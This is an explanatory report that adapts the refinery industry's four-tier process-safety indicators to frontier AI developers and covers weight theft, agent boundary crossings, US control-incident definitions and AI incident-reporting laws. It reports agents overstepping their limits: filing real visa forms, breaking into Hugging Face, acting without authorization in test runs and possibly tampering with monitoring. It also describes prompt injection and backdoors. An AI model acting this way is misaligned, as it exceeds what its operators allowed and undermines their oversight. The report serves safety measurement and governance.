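# Leading and lagging safety indicators for AI developers, modeled on process-safety tiers

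## How the process industries count major-accident warnings in four tiers

Process safety is the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases from industrial plants. It doesn't cover slips, falls and other personal injuries. Refineries and chemical plants track it with indicators, which are regular counts of failures or of safety work. A lagging indicator measures harm or failure that has already happened, such as the number of large chemical releases in a year. A leading indicator should reveal weakness before harm occurs, such as the share of safety inspections that crews finished on time. Since 2010, a US standard for refineries and petrochemical plants has sorted these indicators into four tiers, with the worst releases in Tier 1 and lapses in routine safety work in Tier 4.

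Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have a similar measurement problem. Their worst possible accidents are rare, so a year without one is weak evidence of safety. Nobody appears to have published a scheme that applies all four tiers to these developers. Anyone who tries will face choices that the process industries have already made about what counts as a release and how large it must be.

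### Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005, an explosion and fires at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's final report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), operators were restarting a distillation tower after maintenance and pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours without drawing any off. The level gauge showed the liquid falling while it was rising, and a separate high-level alarm did not sound. The liquid filled the 170-foot tower, overflowed into the pipe at its top and raised the pressure until three relief valves opened.

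For six minutes the valves sent liquid to a blowdown drum, a vessel for emergency discharges with a stack that opened directly to the air. The drum overfilled, liquid shot out of the stack, and the resulting vapor cloud ignited, most likely from an idling pickup truck. All 15 people killed were contractors working in and around temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum.

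There had been warnings for years. The Board counted eight earlier serious releases of flammable material from the same stack and found that most startups of the unit had produced high liquid levels in the tower. Neither Amoco, which owned the refinery until 1999, nor BP investigated these events.

The vent system was also a known weakness. Its design dated from the 1950s, and nobody had connected it to a flare, a burner that destroys flammable vapors before they can form a cloud. In 1992 the federal workplace-safety regulator, OSHA, cited a similar drum and stack as unsafe, then withdrew the citation in a settlement. In 1997 Amoco replaced the unit's drum and stack with similar equipment, although its own standards called for something like a flare at any major modification. BP engineers proposed a flare connection in 2002, but the company chose a cheaper option. The Board's investigators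 concluded that a flare would have prevented the accident or greatly reduced its severity (Oil & Gas Journal, *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*).

BP tracked its personal-injury rate, roughly the number of recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers per year, and the rate looked good. At the Board's urging, BP commissioned an outside review of its five US refineries under James Baker, the former Secretary of State. The Baker Panel, formally the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), concluded that BP had "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign of acceptable process safety. This misinterpretation gave the company false confidence.

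The mistake is easy to make because both numbers are called safety measures. A fall usually hurts one person and has causes such as poor footing or an unsafe ladder, while an explosion results from problems such as corrosion, faulty alarms or an undersized drum. A ladder-safety campaign can therefore lower the injury rate without reducing the risk of an explosion. An injury rate can also fall because people stop reporting injuries, and the Board found that some Texas City staff feared retaliation if they raised safety problems.

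### From the investigation to a standard

In March 2007 the Board asked the American Petroleum Institute (API), the US oil industry's trade association, and the United Steelworkers union to develop a national standard for process safety indicators. The Board wanted both leading and lagging indicators, some for nationwide public reporting and some for use at individual sites. *API Presentation to U.S. CSB Panel Discussion* (2012) reports that API started in May 2008 and formed a committee with members from industry, labor organizations, government and universities. API published the standard, Recommended Practice 754, on 22 April 2010.

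The American Petroleum Institute (API) published the third edition of *Recommended Practice 754* in August 2021, according to its web page on the standard. Companies that submit data use API's *Guide to Reporting Process Safety Events* (2022), which reproduces that edition's definitions and thresholds. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, maintains a companion text, *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022). API and CCPS reviewed their definitions together, and the CCPS guide covers the lower tiers in more detail.

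### Containment, barriers and demands

The basic unit of counting is a loss of primary containment, an unplanned or uncontrolled release of material from the vessel or pipe meant to hold it. The material need not be toxic or flammable. Releases of steam, nitrogen and compressed air also count because they can injure people.

A release still counts as a loss of containment if secondary containment, such as a dike around the tank, catches all of it. CCPS reasons that even a release caught by secondary systems is evidence of weak protection further upstream. API applies similar logic to relief valves. The discharge from a valve that opens at the right pressure is still unplanned, so it also counts as a loss of containment.

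A barrier is a technical or human safeguard meant to stop a hazard from becoming an accident. CCPS prefers the term "protection layer" and describes eight of them, from the chemistry and design of the process to the emergency crews. Alarms and automatic shutdowns act before a release, while flares, dikes and fire crews limit the damage afterwards. Barriers are usually pictured using the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which each barrier is a slice with holes and an accident happens only if there is a path through all the slices.

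A demand is an occasion when a barrier has to act. At Texas City, the rising pressure placed a demand on the three relief valves, which opened. The drum behind them then faced a demand too, but was too small to meet it.

The standard also excludes some events from the count. A worker's fall from a ladder in a process unit counts only if a chemical release caused it. Office fires don't count, and neither do events involving trucks, unless the trucks are connected to the process, being connected or disconnected, or serving as on-site storage. The standard excludes research laboratories but includes pilot plants. The company that operates the site is responsible for the count, which must include injuries to contractors.

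### Tier 1 and Tier 2: releases that did harm or could have

Tier 1 events are losses of containment with greater consequences, and Tier 2 events are those with lesser ones. The main triggers in the current edition are these:

| Trigger | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Injury to an employee or contractor | Death, or an injury that leaves the person unfit for work on any later day | Any other recordable injury, such as one that needs treatment beyond first aid |
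| Harm to an outsider | Death or hospital admission | No trigger |
| Community evacuation or shelter-in-place | Any official order, including a precautionary one | No trigger |
| Fire or explosion | Direct cost of $100,000 or more | Direct cost of $2,500 or more, but below $100,000 |
| Amount released within any one hour | At least the Tier 1 threshold quantity | At least the Tier 2 threshold quantity, but below Tier 1 |

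Any one trigger suffices. An event that meets a Tier 1 trigger goes into Tier 1 and nowhere else.

"Direct cost" covers repairs, cleanup and disposal of material. It excludes fines, lost production and lost product, so a fire that stops a unit for a month can still have a direct cost under $100,000.

Discharges from relief valves and other engineered relief systems have a stricter rule because designers intended them to disperse safely. They count in Tier 1 or Tier 2 by quantity only if something else also went wrong, such as liquid falling to the ground, the discharge reaching a place where it could endanger people, staff on site having to evacuate or shelter, or the authorities closing a road.

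The threshold quantity is the amount of a material whose release within one hour puts an event in a given tier. API sorts materials into eight categories by hazard, and three of them show the range:

| Material | Tier 1 outdoors | Tier 1 indoors | Tier 2 outdoors | Tier 2 indoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most toxic if inhaled (category 1) | 5 kg | 0.5 kg | 0.5 kg | 0.25 kg |
| Flammable gases (category 5) | 500 kg | 50 kg | 50 kg | 25 kg |
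| Highly flammable liquids (category 6) | 1,000 kg | 100 kg | 100 kg | 50 kg |

The Tier 1 threshold for indoor releases is a tenth of the outdoor one, because vapor collects in a closed space, and people there are closer to it and have fewer ways out.

In a hypothetical leak, a pump seal fails outdoors and releases 300 kg of a highly flammable category 6 solvent in 40 minutes. Nobody is hurt, nothing burns and no official orders anyone to evacuate or take shelter. The leak is a Tier 2 event because 300 kg falls between the outdoor thresholds of 100 kg for Tier 2 and 1,000 kg for Tier 1. If the pump were indoors, the same leak would be a Tier 1 event, because the indoor threshold for Tier 1 is 100 kg.

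Suppose the release is outdoors again, and the spray hits a fitter in the eyes. If a doctor declares him unfit for work the next day, the event becomes Tier 1, even if only a cupful escaped. It also becomes Tier 1 if the fire department orders the neighbors to stay indoors as a precaution. If instead the solvent catches fire and does $40,000 of damage with no other consequence, the event stays in Tier 2.

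A leak's tier also depends on how quickly the material escapes. If 1,200 kg of the solvent leaks evenly over 24 hours, 50 kg escapes in any one hour, which is below the outdoor threshold for Tier 2. But if the crew cannot establish how long the leak lasted, CCPS tells them to assume that it all escaped within one hour, which makes the same leak a Tier 1 event.

In a plain count, an explosion with many deaths has the same weight as one lost working day. The 2021 edition therefore made severity weights compulsory for Tier 1 events. CCPS's version scores five kinds of consequence: harm to people, fire cost, quantity released, effect on the community and environmental damage off site. Each can add 1, 3, 9 or 27 points, for a maximum of 135. The invented indoor leak, at three times its threshold and with no dike around it, would score 3. An event on the scale of Texas City would score 27 for its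 deaths alone.

### Tier 3: challenges to the safety system

Tier 3 indicators count challenges to the safety system that did not become Tier 1 or Tier 2 events. The American Petroleum Institute gave the Board four examples from the standard.

One type of warning is an excursion beyond a safe operating limit, such as too much liquid in a tower. The repeated high liquid levels during startups at Texas City would be in this category. Another type is a demand on a safety system. CCPS counts these demands whether or not the system worked, so it would include an automatic shutdown that stopped a runaway reactor as well as one that failed to activate.

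Inspection results outside acceptable limits also count, such as a pipe wall that has worn too thin. To prevent inflated counts, CCPS treats each pipe circuit as one event, however many thin spots the inspector measures. The last example is a small release. If 60 kg of the solvent had escaped outdoors and triggered nothing else, the release would be below Tier 2 but still worth recording.

Many Tier 3 events are near misses, events that could have become incidents but did not. CCPS adds that the event must have had a reasonable potential to escalate into serious harm, which leaves room for judgment. It also warns that near-miss reports tend to rise when a company first starts collecting them, and considers this a good sign because people have begun to notice and report near misses. A higher Tier 3 count can therefore result from a more dangerous plant or from workers who report more candidly.

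### Tier 4: the state of safety work

Tier 4 indicators measure whether safety work is being done. The standard's examples, as API presented them in 2012, are closing process safety action items, completing training on schedule, inspecting and maintaining safety-critical equipment, and holding emergency drills. For equipment checks, API includes both whether they were completed and what the results were.

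CCPS supplies formulas for many such measures. The one for overdue actions is

overdue rate = (action items past due ÷ action items currently due) × 100%

so a site with 50 actions due, 8 of them late, stands at 16%. A company can compute the figure separately for audits, hazard analyses and incident investigations, which shows where the backlog sits. Another CCPS formula takes the time a plant spent in production with a safety-critical item in a failed state and divides it by total production time. BP started the Texas City unit after staff had reported faults in the tower's level indicator, its sight glass and a pressure control valve. Had the refinery treated those instruments as safety-critical and kept this measure, the number would have been above zero before the first liquid went in.

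These measures are accurate only if the records behind them are. The Board described a "check the box" mentality at Texas City, where staff signed off on requirements that nobody had met. For a training or inspection percentage to be reliable, someone has to check that the signed-off work was actually done.

The labels "leading" and "lagging" fit the tiers only loosely. A near miss is a lagging indicator because the failure has already occurred, but companies also track near misses as signs of what may come next. CCPS draws no firm line between leading and lagging indicators at Tiers 3 and 4, and it treats even Tier 2 events as possible precursors of Tier 1 events. That last assumption needs to be tested against data.

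### The event rate

A large refinery will have more events than a small one even if both are equally well run. The standard therefore converts counts into a rate:

event rate = (number of events × 200,000) ÷ total hours worked

The 200,000 represents 100 people each working 2,000 hours a year, the same base that US companies use for injury rates. Four Tier 1 events in 2.5 million hours give a rate of 4 × 200,000 ÷ 2,500,000 = 0.32, or about one event a year for every 300 full-time workers. Companies calculate Tier 1 and Tier 2 rates separately, and they may multiply by 1,000,000 hours instead, which would give a rate of 1.6 for the same record. They include contractors' hours in the total but exclude hours on major construction projects, because a surge in construction would lower the rate and make the plant look safer.

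Dividing by hours worked is a compromise. The American Petroleum Institute chose hours because companies already have the data, the measure bears some relation to harm, and it suits many kinds of plant. It also considered throughput and a fire-and-explosion hazard index but judged that neither struck that balance. The drawback is that hours reflect how much people work and only indirectly how dangerous the plant is. A refinery that halved its hours worked through automation but kept the same equipment, hazards and four events would see its rate double to 0.64.

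### Public numbers and site numbers

Every company that follows the standard must keep indicators at all four tiers and report Tiers 1 and 2 publicly each year. Each site gives its employees and their representatives the figures for all four tiers, and it makes a summary of Tiers 1 and 2 available to the local community. Sites may also publish Tiers 3 and 4 locally, but this is optional.

The split exists because only Tier 1 and Tier 2 counts can be compared across sites. A kilogram of chlorine or a hospital admission is the same in Texas and in Ohio, so API can write one definition of a Tier 1 or Tier 2 event and trade associations can collect the counts. Counts of demands on safety systems and overdue inspections depend on which barriers a site has. A plant that blends liquids at room temperature may have few automatic shutdowns to trip, while a high-pressure refinery unit may have dozens,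 and its larger count of demands may reflect more protection. CCPS calls Tiers 3 and 4 too facility-specific for benchmarking. The drawback is that outsiders mostly see records of failures that have already happened, while the earlier warnings stay with the people who run the site.

### The British alternative: two indicators per control

Under HSG254, a guide from the UK Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace-safety regulator, a company starts instead by identifying the controls that protect against a major accident. It then gives each control one leading and one lagging indicator. In an invented example, the leading indicator for relief valves might be the share of valve tests done on schedule, and the lagging indicator might be the number of valves that failed to open at the right pressure.

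Pairing the indicators lets a site check each number against the other. If valves keep failing even though every test is on time, the tests are poor or too far apart. A site with late tests and no failures yet may simply have been lucky. The four tiers do not require this comparison, since a company can choose its Tier 3 and Tier 4 indicators from different parts of the plant. But HSG254 has no common severity scale like Tiers 1 and 2, so its paired numbers are more useful to a site's managers than to anyone comparing companies.

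A plant can use both methods, and API relied on the British work when it defended its own. It quoted the safety researcher Andrew Hopkins, who concluded from the Executive's document that indicators must measure how well the controls work. He wrote that whether people call them lead or lag is "ultimately of little consequence."

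## What an AI developer has to contain, and where the boundary lies

A refinery's boundary is the wall of a pipe or tank, so it is rarely unclear whether gasoline has escaped. An AI developer has to choose a boundary before it can count losses of containment. API's refinery standard, *Process Safety Performance Indicators for the Refining and Petrochemical Industries* (first edition, 2010), says its method may also suit other industries where a loss of containment could cause harm.

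Three things could escape a developer's control: the model's weights, an agent's actions, and dangerous help to users. Each has its own boundary, and different people can notice when something crosses it.

### Model weights

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's filters, monitoring or account bans. The boundary for weights is the set of machines and people that the developer has approved to hold or use them. A release occurs when a copy ends up anywhere else, whether an outsider steals it, an employee takes it home or an AI agent writes it to an unapproved server.

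A developer can also lose control of weights that stay where they are. In *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026), the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA advise AI developers to pay particular attention to channels for copying weights and for "unmonitored model inference," which means running the model where nobody is watching. The boundary should therefore cover how the weights are used as well as where they are.

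Usually only the developer can detect a theft of model weights, through access logs and records of network traffic. Outsiders find out only if the thief publishes the copy or uses it carelessly. A count of zero can mean that no theft occurred or that the developer failed to detect one.

### An agent's actions

An agent is an AI model that acts through tools such as a browser, a code runner or a company's systems. Its task sets its boundary, which covers the systems it may reach, what it may do in them and the people it may contact. A release is an action outside that boundary.

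*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. A model's task was to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, none of which the department processed.

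Some of an agent's limits are technical, such as a network filter that allows only listed websites, while others are only instructions. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* gives the example of a purchasing agent that may compare offers but not place orders. If the agent's account can place orders, only the instruction prevents the agent from doing so.

Security specialists distrust such instructions. *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (Help Net Security, 2026) covers guidance from Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon's cloud business, Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute and their co-authors, who warn that an agent may ignore a prompt or an attacker may override it. They want companies to enforce limits outside the model, for instance with software that checks every tool call against a policy. This is good advice about barriers, but an instruction can mark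 a boundary even if it is a poor barrier. If the purchasing agent orders a laptop, it has crossed that boundary, even though there was no technical control to fail. A developer that counted only broken technical controls would miss this breach, and it could improve its record by having fewer controls.

The developer has to write down the boundary before the agent starts work, or it can decide afterwards that an action was within scope. The agencies ask operators to define each agent's intended security boundary and scope of action, according to a legal summary in the National Law Review. But the developer still sets the boundary, and an agent with very broad permissions has few limits to break. A low count of boundary crossings is therefore hard to interpret without a description of what the agents were allowed to do.

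More people can observe an agent's release than a theft of weights. The developer has records from the model, the software around it, the host machine and the network. It can also plant "canaries," decoys placed where no agent should be, which raise an alarm when an agent touches them. The owner of the system that the agent reached has separate logs. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by the chief operating officer of the security vendor Mitiga, argues that those logs are better evidence because the receiving system creates them, not the agent.

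### Dangerous help to users

The boundary here separates the help a developer allows from the help it prohibits, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. The barriers are training the model to refuse, filtering requests and answers, and banning abusive accounts. A release is an answer that gives prohibited help, perhaps because the user disguised the request.

The developer can see that a user has got past its safeguards if it keeps and reviews conversations. The user also knows but has good reason to keep quiet, and the victim of a later attack would probably never learn that a model had contributed. Outside testers can send prohibited requests and measure how often the safeguards fail, but their results give little indication of how many real users get past them. In 2025, US officials reviewed the monitoring of deployed AI systems through three workshops and a literature review, and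 found repeated calls for more guidance on how to do it (NIST, 2026).

Dangerous help fits the idea of containment least well of the three candidates, because a chatbot is supposed to send answers out and the failure lies in which answer it sent. A refinery that sells gasoline to an arsonist has not had a loss of primary containment. It therefore makes sense to reserve "containment breach" for cases where model weights or an agent's actions cross a boundary the developer had set, and to count failures of misuse safeguards separately. This division is a proposal, and no industry standard backs it. Counting misuse failures separately doesn't imply that they are less harmful, since help with a weapon could be worse than most things an agent does outside its task.

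### The US definitions of October 2026

NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology), CISA (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) and the NSA (the National Security Agency) issued their joint guidance on 16 October 2026. It lists ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The guidance refers to AI as "super intelligence," or SI. ExecutiveGov attributes the wording to an executive order that told agencies to use the term instead of "artificial intelligence."

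NIST, NSA and CISA say a control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's limits. Those limits can be policies, controls or security measures, stated or implied, and must serve to define the task or ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the action.

A control near-miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. Under this definition, an agent need not have done anything yet. For example, if staff discover that a supposedly sealed test machine has a working internet connection, they have probably found a near-miss, even if no agent has used the connection.

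The agencies compare their term with the legal definition of a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target. In a control incident, the AI system is the source. One event can be both. If an agent breaks into another company's server, the developer has a control incident and the other company has a cybersecurity incident. An agent can also cause a control incident without a break-in, by making an unauthorized payment or operating machinery without permission. When an outsider steals model weights, the AI system is the target, so the theft is only a cybersecurity incident.

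An event can meet the definition without an outside victim. An agent that switches off its own monitoring inside a company's test system has compromised human oversight, so the event counts if the action was significant. The process industries likewise count a leak that a dike caught. In a press release four days later, the NSA (2026) described control incidents more loosely, as significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent." A developer that worked from the press release might leave out events that stayed inside its own network. The document's definition is safer to use, and even the press release lists moving sensitive data to unauthorized internal systems as a form of incident.

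Neither text defines "significant." The agencies list common severity scores as future work and tell organizations to set their own for now, so two developers could follow the definition and still report different numbers.

### The dispute over hijacked agents

The agencies treat actions that an attacker directed as instructed, and exclude them. Their two examples are prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page, and a backdoored model, which somebody has deliberately altered to misbehave. If an agent emails customer records to a stranger, that could be a control incident if the agent acted unprompted, but not if hidden text on a web page caused it to send the email.

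Mitiga's executive calls this exclusion a blind spot, and it is a large one for agents already in use. OWASP, which catalogs software security risks, links prompt injection to six of the ten categories on its list of agent risks, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026).

There is a good reason to separate the two kinds of event, which is that they have different remedies. After a hijacking, a company needs to keep hostile text away from the agent or limit what the agent can do with it. After an uninstructed action, it has to ask why the agent left its task when nobody was pushing it. The government also plans to deal with attacks elsewhere. NIST is considering a new edition of its main incident-response guide with one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another on misuse and malfunction,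 as MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reported. Hoefer adds that a White House task force is already looking at breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. (A jailbreak is a user's attempt to talk a model out of its safeguards.)

That reasoning works for response teams but less well for counting events. To apply the exclusion, a company must know why the agent acted, and it may at first know only what the agent did. A language model receives its operator's instructions and any text it retrieves as one stream, with no reliable marking of which parts are commands. Participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop warned that ordinary network and identity monitoring may not detect prompt injection, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Two companies could classify identical events differently because one has better logs.

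Other definitions avoid the problem by ignoring motive. The US Government Accountability Office's definition of a cyber incident, quoted in Control Global's *Issues with Identifying Control System Cyber Incidents* (2024), includes events "whether resulting from malicious activity or not." Refineries also count a loss of primary containment regardless of its cause. A developer could likewise count every boundary crossing and record the cause in a separate field, which it can correct as the investigation proceeds. Anyone who wants only control incidents can then filter for them.

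The invented cases below show how the US term and the broader count would differ. They are illustrations and come from no published scheme.

| Invented case | Control incident? | Containment breach? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent assigned to a practice server logs in to the live one | Yes, if significant | Yes |
| An agent, uninstructed, copies weights to an unapproved server inside the company | Yes, if significant | Yes |
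| Hidden text on a web page causes an agent to email out private files | No, an attacker directed it | Yes, with the cause recorded as an attack |
| An outsider steals the weights | No, the AI system is the target | Yes |
| Staff find an open internet connection on a test machine before any agent uses it | No, a near miss | No, a near miss |
| A user tricks a chatbot into giving prohibited weapons advice | No | No, a misuse-safeguard failure |

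### Where the comparison with chemicals breaks down

The refinery standard uses the mass of a chemical release to classify a large leak as Tier 1, even if it hurts nobody. There is no comparable measure for an agent's actions. A developer could count messages sent, systems reached or bytes moved, but one command to a hospital's network could matter more than a thousand visits to a public website. Severity would have to depend on what the agent gained access to and what followed.

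Even counting events is harder than counting leaks. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found unauthorized real-world activity in 10 of 122 test runs, as Eurasia Review reported. Those 10 runs contained 19 separate actions, so the total is 10 or 19, depending on whether runs or actions are counted. CCPS settled a similar question for worn pipes by counting each circuit once, and a developer would need an equivalent rule, such as one event per run.

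A thief can copy model weights and leave the originals in place. An operator can discover a chemical leak by comparing what went into a tank with what is still there, but a developer can't detect a copied file this way. A stolen copy also doesn't disperse as a leaked chemical does, and it can be copied again indefinitely. A crew can close a valve and state when a leak ended, but a developer that recovers one stolen copy can't be sure there are no others. A threshold based on the amount released within one hour therefore means little for weights.

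Unlike chemicals, AI agents may look for a way out of containment. The US agencies advise developers to design controls on the assumption that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities," and to keep monitoring systems and logs out of agents' reach. A refinery gauge can fail, as one did at Texas City, but the liquid in the tower can't tamper with it. An agent might be able to tamper with its monitoring, in which case the breach and the missing record of it would have the same cause.

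Developers also open the boundary on purpose when they launch an agent as a product and let customers connect it to their email, files and payment systems. Reaching those systems is then part of the agent's job. Permitted emissions are a rough equivalent in the process industries. The current edition of API's standard (API, 2021) excludes routine emissions from permitted or regulated sources but still has companies assess emissions from an upset, when the process is not running normally. An agent's approved access could be treated the same way as a permitted emission, but the weakness of this approach is that developers largely decide for themselves what access to approve.

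Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download. This is planned, so it isn't a breach, and afterwards there is no boundary around those weights left to cross. A company that published every model it trained would have a perfect record on weight containment, so the indicator is informative only for models that a developer has decided to keep closed.

### Is a test environment a laboratory or a pilot plant?

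The refinery standard excludes research laboratories but includes pilot plants, where engineers try out a process before building it at full size. Whether an AI developer's test environment counts as a laboratory or a pilot plant has a large effect on the count, because the breaches developers disclosed in 2026 came largely from training and testing. Between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 such cases, about half of which reached an outside party, according to a Mitiga executive in TechRadar. Adding other documented instances, the executive estimates that the total is probably over 80. If test environments count as laboratories, a scheme copied directly from the refineries would record none of these cases.

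The laboratory view has some merit, because testers try to provoke failures, and a developer that tests aggressively will find more of them than one that barely tests. In the British tests, the institute allowed internet access and switched off some of the providers' safeguards to see the models' full abilities.

But a developer's final tests are more like a pilot plant than a laboratory bench. A bench usually holds small amounts of material, which is probably why API leaves it out, while the final tests use the full model, often the same one the developer is about to sell. The model may also have fewer safeguards during testing. CISA said the October guidance was particularly for "pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards," according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Pilot plants are also where some hazards tend to show up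 first, according to *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, a reference work for engineers. A count that began only at product launch would leave out that early information.

A developer might ask for an exemption for tests that are cut off from the internet. API exempts new construction that is "positively isolated" from a running process, for example by an air gap, but only until process fluids go in. By the same logic, an isolated test environment is exempt only until somebody loads the model. After that, isolation is a barrier that can fail. TechRadar describes Anthropic tests in which models were told they were in an offline simulation, but the machines had a live internet connection because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner. An exemption for isolated tests would have covered those machines because they were supposed to be offline.

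Some AI research resembles bench work. An experiment on a small model with no tools has little that could escape, so a developer could reasonably leave it out. An agent that attacks a dummy server set up as its target is doing its task, so the attack doesn't count as a crossing. Developers should also keep figures for tests separate from figures for products. The 10 runs out of 122 came from tests with weakened safeguards, so they provide little evidence of how often a commercial agent leaves its task.

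If an outside evaluator runs a developer's model on its own machines, a breach there could be missing from the developer's figures. The evaluator is in much the same position as a tolling plant, which processes another company's material for a fee. In the 2010 edition, API applies the standard to the company that owns and operates the process. For tolling, it only asks the company to encourage its partner to consider the standard. To avoid missing such breaches, a developer could record every breach that involves one of its models and note who was running the environment.

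## What laws and company schemes already make reportable

A developer defining a serious event can start from existing reporting rules. California and the European Union require developers of the most capable models to report certain incidents, and New York and Illinois will do so from 1 January 2027. These laws mostly cover disasters. OpenAI has a voluntary scheme for publishing its own cases, which also includes minor misbehavior but doesn't grade it.

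### The state laws and the European rules

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires developers to report any "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model, which means a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Four kinds of event qualify:

1. Unauthorized access to a model's weights, or unauthorized changes or copying, that results in death or bodily injury.
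2. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has become real.
3. Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury.
4. Deception by a model against its developer that subverts the developer's controls or monitoring. It must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behavior and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk."

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

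Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeats the four triggers almost word for word. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026 and called on Congress to pass something similar, the Daily Herald reported. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (RAISE Act) lists the same four events, according to Wikipedia's summary. When New York amended the act in March 2026, it kept a much shorter reporting deadline than California's, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

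The EU's AI Act has two reporting duties. Article 73 applies to "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants, and Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk," the legal category for the most capable ones. The European Commission (2025) treated the two duties separately in its draft guidance on Article 73. Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026.

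Article 55 of the EU AI Act is the relevant one for frontier developers. They can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice or in some other way, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Code sets a different reporting deadline for each type of harm, and *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, lists them.

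| Rules | Trigger | Deadline for the first report | Recipient | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Yes, since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | No, from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief | State emergency management agency and Attorney General | No, from 1 January 2027 |
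| EU, Article 55 and Code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Yes, since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| EU, Article 55 and Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same | Same |
| EU, Article 55 and Code | Death | 10 days | Same | Same |
| EU, Article 55 and Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | Same | Same |

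All three state laws also require a developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under the EU Code, a developer follows its first report with updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

### Harm, breach or close call

Most of the triggers require harm. Under the state laws, a single bodily injury is enough if it results from loss of control or from tampering with the weights, but property damage alone must exceed $1 billion. If an agent destroyed $900 million worth of other companies' data without injuring or deceiving anyone, its developer would not have to report it in California. Under API's refinery standard, a fire becomes a Tier 1 event at $100,000 of direct cost, one ten-thousandth of the state laws' $1 billion threshold.

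The EU Code has the clearest rule requiring developers to report a breach even if it causes no harm. Its serious incidents include major cybersecurity breaches such as the theft of model weights, as AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains. If an outsider copies a model's weights and does nothing with them, the Code gives the developer five days to report the theft, but California doesn't require a report until someone is hurt.

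SB 53 has a second, wider definition of a critical safety incident in its whistleblower section. According to FindLaw, that definition includes theft of model weights that causes any amount of property damage. The wider definition doesn't change what the developer must report.

California's deception trigger also does not require an injury. It is closer to a pure breach than the other three triggers, but the developer still has to judge whether the episode demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe, so an agent that switched off a monitor to finish a routine task might not qualify.

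None of these laws has a general requirement to report close calls. The 24-hour rule refers to an imminent risk, but it applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that the EU Code also covers cases where the developer reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm. The harm itself must still have happened.

Legislators considered wider triggers. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which the governor vetoed in 2024, defined a safety incident as one that "demonstrably increases the risk" of critical harm. Its list included the escape of model weights, a critical failure of controls, and a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. According to the law firm Willkie (2025), the version of New York's act that the legislature first passed also covered incidents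 that gave evidence of increased risk. In the final versions, only the deception trigger retains any of this approach.

Researchers have tended to favor the wider scope. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses a working definition of "incident" that includes both harmful events and near misses, though it found no consensus on the term as of July 2025. The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA also defines near misses, but it is voluntary.

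### The Hugging Face breach under two laws

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI notified EU authorities, but California officials said the incident fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The brief does not give the officials' reasoning, but most of the difference comes from how the rules are worded.

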